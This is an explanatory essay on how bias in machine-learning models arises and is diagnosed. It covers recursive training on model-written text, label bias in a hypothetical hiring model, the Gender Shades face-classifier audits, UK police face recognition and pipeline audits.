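*The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin, 2026) provides the clearest experimental evidence that bias can grow. The researchers first trained a very small version of Qwen on 27,752 human-written biographies of people in 28 professions. For five rounds, the model then wrote new biographies and trained on them. After each round, it read real biographies and chose between the person's profession and a similar one. For each profession, the researchers compared how often the model was right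 about men and about women, then combined the 28 differences into an average that gives large differences extra weight.

The gap was 13.2 points after the first training on human text. It grew to 19.4 points after five rounds in which the model completed biographies from their opening words and trained on the results. With the same amount of training on human text alone, it ended at 12.6. For nurses, the gap grew from 9 points to 43 because the model increasingly failed to recognize male nurses. The gap did not grow for every profession, and for surgeons a small gap disappeared.

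In another version of the experiment, the model wrote whole biographies after seeing three examples. The gap peaked at 18.8 points in the second round and fell back to 13.5 by the fifth. By then, the model's score on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge had dropped from 42.1% to 24.6%, about what guessing would give, so the gap may have shrunk because the model was getting worse at everything. Across four versions of the experiment, the gap was above 13.2 points in all 20 measurements after training on model-written text and in none of those for human text alone.

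A team might well miss the growing bias. In the first version, the model's predictions of its own training text improved in every round, so the figure that developers watch during training looked better as the bias grew. The general-knowledge score fell from 42.1% to 32.1%, but it also fell to 34.6% with human text alone, so a team that noticed the decline would have had little reason to connect it with gender.

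Other experiments found no steady growth in bias. In *Equilibrium Dynamics and Mitigation of Gender Bias in Synthetically Generated Data* (2025), Kattamuri, Vats and colleagues gave a small Google model sets of instructions with low, medium or high gender bias. The model wrote new instructions based on these, then more based on its own, for three generations. Bias, measured by similarity of meaning, rose from 0.080 to 0.109 when the starting set had low bias and fell from 0.273 to 0.203 when it had high bias. The researchers conclude that the text drifts toward the model's own level of bias.

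That conclusion is tentative, because the most biased set was still well above the supposed final level of 0.11 to 0.13 when the experiment ended. On a second measure, which counted stereotyped pairings of pronouns and jobs, bias rose by 71% in the low-bias set and 24% in the medium-bias set, but hardly changed in the high-bias set. The researchers also never retrained the model, so the experiment covers only the writing half of the loop.

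In *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs*, Kovač, Perez and colleagues (2025) retrained models for 20 generations and kept adding new human text. With one collection of tweets, quality and variety hardly changed when one sixteenth of the added text was model-written. Both declined more as that share rose to about half, but larger shares made little further difference.

The test for political bias used tweets by US senators, with varying mixes of left-wing and right-wing ones. A strong lean in either direction weakened over the generations, mainly because neutral tweets replaced extreme ones. A moderate left-wing lean grew stronger, and a moderate right-wing lean turned into a left-wing one. So the same procedure could reduce, amplify or reverse a bias, depending on the human text.

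Part of this drift may come from the models Kovač and colleagues started with. Each generation began with a fresh copy of one of four small models, which could add its own lean each time. Another language model rated the tweets' politics, so the results also depend on what that model rates as neutral. In all three experiments, the model-written text came from a few models with about two billion weights or fewer. Model-written text on the web comes from many models, some of them much larger, and their biases may partly cancel out or, if they are similar, add up.

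## How can one find out which route a bias took, and what repairs it?

A higher error rate for one group can have several causes, and they need different repairs. More photographs of women fixed the smile detector, but more ratings of women did not help the hiring model. Face recognition programs, which decide whether two photographs show the same person, also make errors that need different repairs. *FRTE Demographics*, a summary of tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, separates missed matches from false matches. In a missed match, the program fails to match two photographs of one person, often because the camera underexposed dark skin or pointed at a very tall person from the wrong angle. Better lighting would help with missed matches but do little about false matches, in which the program matches two different people. False matches happen even with excellent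 photographs, and one possible reason is that the developer trained the program on too few faces from some group.

### Changing one thing at a time

The most direct way to find a cause is to change one part of the process, leave the rest alone and measure the gap between the groups again.

| Change | What a smaller gap suggests | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Add data from the same source | The model had too few examples of the group | If nothing changes, the new data may just repeat the old faults |
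| Have independent people relabel a sample | The old labels treated the groups differently | The new annotators may share some of the old ones' errors |
| Change the target variable | The old target was a worse proxy for one group | The new target may be a poor proxy in some other way |
| Retrain with new random seeds | If only some versions have a small gap, the data don't settle which model is best | If the gap is stable, any of the other causes remains possible |
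| Change the objective, for example by giving the group more weight | The old objective let the model neglect the group | Extra weight can also make up for a shortage of data |
| Collect outcomes for people normally refused | The old records were missing people who would have succeeded | The result covers only the kinds of people the team accepted |

The last change, the exploration a lender can do with small loans, usually costs the most. Retraining with new random seeds costs the least and is useful whatever the cause turns out to be. If ten seeds give gaps ranging from 12 to 20 points, a drop from 16 to 14 after some other change is weak evidence that the change helped.

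### A hiring model with a 16-point gap

Suppose a company trains a model on managers' ratings of its employees and uses it to pick applicants for interviews. To check the model, the company gives a large group of applicants a practical test, which examiners grade without knowing anyone's name or gender. Those who pass include 400 men and 400 women. The model would have rejected 14% of these men and 30% of these women.

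The company doubles the number of women in the training data, and hardly anything changes. It then asks outside assessors to rate the work of 2,000 of the employees, again without names. It trains one model on the managers' ratings of those 2,000 and another on the assessors'.

| Training data | Capable men rejected | Capable women rejected | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original records | 14% | 30% | 16 points |
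| Twice as many women | 14% | 29% | 15 points |
| 2,000 records, managers' ratings | 15% | 31% | 16 points |
| Same 2,000 records, assessors' ratings | 14% | 22% | 8 points |

The last two models differ only in their labels, so the managers' ratings very probably cause a large part of the gap. Without the third row, the choice of the 2,000 employees could also have explained the improvement. The second row makes a shortage of data unlikely to be the main cause but doesn't rule it out, because the extra ratings came from the same managers and more records might help once the labels are better.

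Half is only an estimate, because with 400 people in each group, each gap has a margin of error of more than 5 points. The share due to each cause can also depend on which one the company fixes first. Suppose that better ratings alone cut the gap from 16 points to 8, better information about applicants alone cuts it to 12, and the two together remove it. The missing information then accounts for 4 points if the company fixes it first and 8 points if it fixes it second.

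The remaining 8 points could have several explanations. The assessors saw only the work that managers had assigned, and if women got the duller projects, even a fair assessor would underrate them. Resumes may describe women's experience less completely than men's. The records also cover only people the company hired. Retraining with new random seeds, using a different target and interviewing some of the rejected applicants would help to separate these explanations.

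*Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026), which deals with the scoring of applications, explains mathematically why correct labels may not be enough. If the error in the labels depends only on a person's group, then

gap = gap with true labels + (difference in label error × how well the inputs reveal the group)

In the earlier example of resumes that mention a women's club, the raters' error differed by 1 point between men and women. Estimated from the resumes alone, the chance that the writer was a man averaged 59% for resumes written by men and 41% for those written by women, a difference of 0.18. The labels therefore added 1 × 0.18 = 0.18 points to the gap. Correcting the labels would remove this part of the gap but leave the other part, which may be above zero. Making the inputs reveal less about the writer's gender can reduce both parts.

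### Tests that share the fault

The company learned all this only because it had a practical test that the managers didn't grade. Suppose it had used the managers' ratings instead, and the managers had rated 50 of 200 capable women as unsuitable. A model that copied every rating would have missed a quarter of the women who were capable by the practical test, but checking it against the ratings would have shown no mistakes.

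Faulty test labels can reverse the apparent direction of an error. In *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026), researchers trained programs to mark the area an object covers in a picture, after shrinking some of the marked areas in the training data. The programs marked too much when judged by the shrunken areas, but too little when judged by the true ones. A developer with only the faulty labels would have tried to correct the programs in the wrong direction.

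A test set can also be sampled in the same way as the training data, which is a common form of what Suresh and Guttag call evaluation bias. If both contain few women, a model that fails on women can still get an excellent average score.

### Faces from six parliaments

In the best-known study of this problem, *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. They first examined two existing sets of test photographs and found that 79.6% and 86.2% of the people in them had lighter skin. Women with darker skin made up only 4.4% of the set the US government released, although its makers had aimed for geographic diversity.

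So they built their own from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose these countries because their parliaments had high shares of women and their populations lie toward opposite ends of the range of skin color. A dermatologist assigned each person one of six standard skin types, which the researchers grouped into lighter and darker. In April and May 2017, they ran the portraits through programs sold by Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. The table gives the share of each group that the programs misclassified.

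| Program | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 10.0% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 12.1% |

The choice of test photographs makes a big difference to the last column. If each group's error rate stayed the same on the government's set, IBM's program would have an overall error of about 5.1% instead of 12.1%, because that set has so few darker-skinned women.

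Image quality can't fully explain the results. The European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones, so Buolamwini and Gebru looked separately at South Africa, whose portraits were of good quality and whose parliament includes people of both skin groups. There, the programs misclassified between 23.8% and 36.0% of the darker-skinned women and none of the lighter-skinned women. There were only about 27 lighter-skinned women, but the difference is so large that the small number hardly matters.

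The study couldn't establish the cause because none of the companies disclosed their training data. A shortage of darker-skinned women in that data is a plausible cause. *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images* (2018) points out that commonly used training sets consist of celebrities and skew toward light skin. But skin color itself may not cause the errors. *Does Face Recognition Error Echo Gender Classification Error?* (2021) describes follow-up experiments in which skin type by itself had a minimal effect. Buolamwini and Gebru had already suggested that face shape, or how people show their gender, might matter more. If so, adding darker-skinned faces to the training data would help only when those faces also varied in these ways.

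All three companies released new versions within seven months of the first test. When researchers repeated it in August 2018, the difference in error rates between the best- and worst-served groups had fallen from 20.8 points to 1.5 for Microsoft, from about 34 to 3.6 for Face++ and from 34.4 to 16.7 for IBM. Amazon's system, which the first test had left out, misclassified 31.4% of the darker-skinned women.

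The improvement was narrow, though. In *Saving Face* (2020), Raji, Gebru and colleagues reported October 2019 tests of programs from Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai on photographs of 80 celebrities. When the programs classified gender, the accuracy gap between the best- and worst-served groups was 0.25 percentage points at Microsoft and 0.5 at Amazon. It was 19.1 points at Clarifai, which nobody had publicly audited for this before. When the programs estimated age, the gap was more than 29 points at both Microsoft and Amazon, and they were again least accurate for darker-skinned women. The researchers suggest that public audits may push companies to fix only the task that was tested. The celebrities' photographs may also have been in the companies' training data, in which case the programs would be less accurate for ordinary people.

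The original problem hasn't disappeared either. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026) tested three gender classifiers on AI-generated faces. On plain portraits of Black women from two image generators, InsightFace was right 39.5% and 58.5% of the time, and DeepFace 32.5% and 58.5%. The third classifier, FairFace, was right at least 95.5% of the time, which suggests that the other two classifiers' errors weren't caused by the generators drawing ambiguous faces.

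Face recognition has improved unevenly too. NIST found in 2019 that most programs were more accurate for some demographic groups than for others. *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026) reports that such differences remain in the latest tests.

British police use face recognition to compare pictures of suspects with more than 19 million custody photographs. The Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, helped commission an independent test of the system. According to the news report *Urgent clarity sought over racial bias in UK police facial recognition technology*, the false match rate at one of the system's lower settings was 0.04% for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. Among Black people, the rate was 0.4% for men and 9.9% for women.

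A repair was available in this case. Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reports that the bias had been known for over a year, and that police forces successfully argued against a more accurate version because it produced fewer potential suspects. In a news report in the AI Incident Database, the Home Office said it had since bought a new algorithm with no statistically significant bias.

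### Planting a bias on purpose

With real data, researchers seldom know how much of a gap comes from any one fault. They can find out more by adding the fault to the training data themselves, in a known way, and then testing the model on undamaged data.

*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* reports experiments on seven datasets. Some experiments removed some or all of a disadvantaged group from the training data, and others changed some of that group's favorable labels to unfavorable ones. The researchers then compared how often the model recognized people in each group who really had the favorable outcome, such as good credit. The table gives the gap in this rate between the groups, in percentage points, for four of the datasets.

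| Prediction and groups | No damage | Group removed | 20% of favorable labels changed | All changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income, by gender | 8 | 21 | 21 | 55 |
| Chest disease, by gender | 1 | 6 | 9 | 48 |
| Good credit, by age | 7 | 6 | 10 | 25 |
| Employment, by ethnicity | 5 | 5 | 5 | 9 |

Removing a group entirely changed the gap significantly in only three of eight comparisons, widening it in two and narrowing it in one. Changing all the favorable labels widened it significantly in six. A model can do without examples of a group if the same inputs predict the outcome in much the same way for everyone, which was probably true of most of these datasets. A shortage of data can matter when that relationship differs between groups, as it does for wedding clothes.

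Adding data can even do harm. When a fifth of the favorable labels were wrong, the gap was smaller in six of the eight comparisons if the training data left out the group entirely, though in five of those six the difference was smaller than the usual variation between runs. The researchers recommend using scarce, carefully labeled data about a group for testing before using it for training. This is good advice because a trustworthy test is useful whatever the cause of the gap.

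They also propose a "data bias profile" with three measurements: how small a group's share of the data is, how much worse a model separates good cases from bad ones in that group, and how accurately the other inputs reveal who belongs to it. In nearly all of the datasets, each measurement rose when the researchers added the matching fault and changed little otherwise. The profile can also show whether it is worth trying to remove inputs that reveal group membership. Removing one such input greatly reduced the gap by marital status in the income data but barely helped in the employment data. The profile has no cutoff for how much bias is too much, and the researchers acknowledge that it may be impossible to tell faulty data from accurate data about groups that really differ.

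Many standard corrections aim for equal results, which is easier than recovering the truth. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job and half of each group are capable, but the ratings mark 20 of the 50 capable women as unsuitable. A model that copies the ratings accepts 50 men and 30 women. If a correction then requires equal numbers, the company accepts 20 more women. If nothing else in the records distinguishes the 70 rejected women from one another, only about 6 of those 20 will be capable, and about 14 capable women will still miss out.

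*ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) tested corrections on artificial data with several kinds of bias planted in it. The usual corrections generally made results equal between groups, but the corrected models had limited accuracy on unbiased data. The paper's own method starts from an explicit description of how the bias arose, including how often it changes a label. A developer can estimate that rate from a small set of examples with clean labels, so the method still depends on having a few trusted labels.

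In the image experiments with shrunken areas, three common fairness methods made little or no difference on pictures of celebrities' faces, and only one of the methods tested consistently reduced the true gap. The methods differed less on pictures of cells.

Even a correct diagnosis doesn't guarantee a repair. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) planted a misleading link in a dataset of colored digits, trained models on it, and located the parts of the models' internal calculations that reflected the link. Suppressing those parts didn't consistently help, and in some versions of the experiment accuracy fell for the worst-served group. Suppressing random parts did more damage, so the method had probably found the right ones, but the models may have used them for other things as well. Black and colleagues also cite corrections that widened the gap they were meant to close.

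### Looking at how a system was made

Experiments are much easier to plan when a team knows where its data came from. Dataset documentation is a written record of who collected the data, where they got it, who labeled it and what the filters removed. The computer scientist Aleksander Madry explained to Communications of the ACM that many tuberculosis scans come from poorer countries with older machines, so a model can learn to recognize the machine instead of the disease. A record of which machine made each scan would let a team check for this. In the same article, Margaret Mitchell, who had helped lead Google's research on AI ethics, said that for many datasets "there isn't a way to trace back problematic sources".

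A pipeline audit examines the choices at every stage, from the target variable to the way people use the results, so it can find faults that a test of outputs misses. When Raji and colleagues looked at which celebrities the companies' programs could name, they found that 74% of those on Clarifai's list were white, compared with 37% on a list Microsoft had released. Amazon didn't publish its list. The researchers' own test, which used equal numbers from each group, couldn't have revealed the makeup of these lists.

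That kind of secrecy is common. Most developers of language models no longer describe their filters in detail, and according to the article, companies that see their data as a competitive advantage are hard to persuade to document it.

Audits of a single stage can be slow and incomplete. In 2020, the lender Upstart agreed to an investigation with the NAACP, a civil rights organization, and the law firm Relman Colfax. The investigators found a legally relevant difference between the approval rates of Black and white applicants. They tried many combinations of inputs and found a less discriminatory but somewhat less accurate model. By the time they finished, Upstart had replaced the model they were examining. Black and colleagues argue that searching the whole process might have found a better alternative sooner, which is reasonable but untested.

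Their own classroom study suggests that people need more than a list of stages to trace a bias to its source. The 37 students heard a 45-minute lecture, with examples, on how each stage can cause harm, and then tried to explain a harm in their chosen field. One team blamed a child-welfare tool's harm to Black communities on the tool's use of only three racial categories, though it is hard to see how that would cause the harm. Others blamed "biased data" in general and proposed collecting more data. The researchers also surveyed published work on fairness and found that most of it deals with the statistical model, while few studies examine the choice of problem or what happens after launch. They propose "pipeline cards", on which a team would record its choices at each stage.

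Maghool and Ceravolo (2026), in *The Gold in Bias*, offer a more detailed guide that matches 30 types of bias to 16 ways of checking for them and 20 countermeasures. The guide draws on published cases and could well help a team notice something it had overlooked, but the researchers didn't test whether teams that use it find the right cause more often.

A checklist can't replace knowledge of the setting. *Equality, Equity, and Causality in Fairness Research* (2026) points out that one can't identify the mechanism behind a measured gap from the gap alone, even with unlimited data. In the hiring company, managers might have rated women one point too low. Or they might have given women less training, which made their work one point worse, and then rated everyone accurately. The ratings would be identical, but the first case calls for new labels and the second for better training for the women.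 To find out which it was, someone has to ask the employees how the company trained them.
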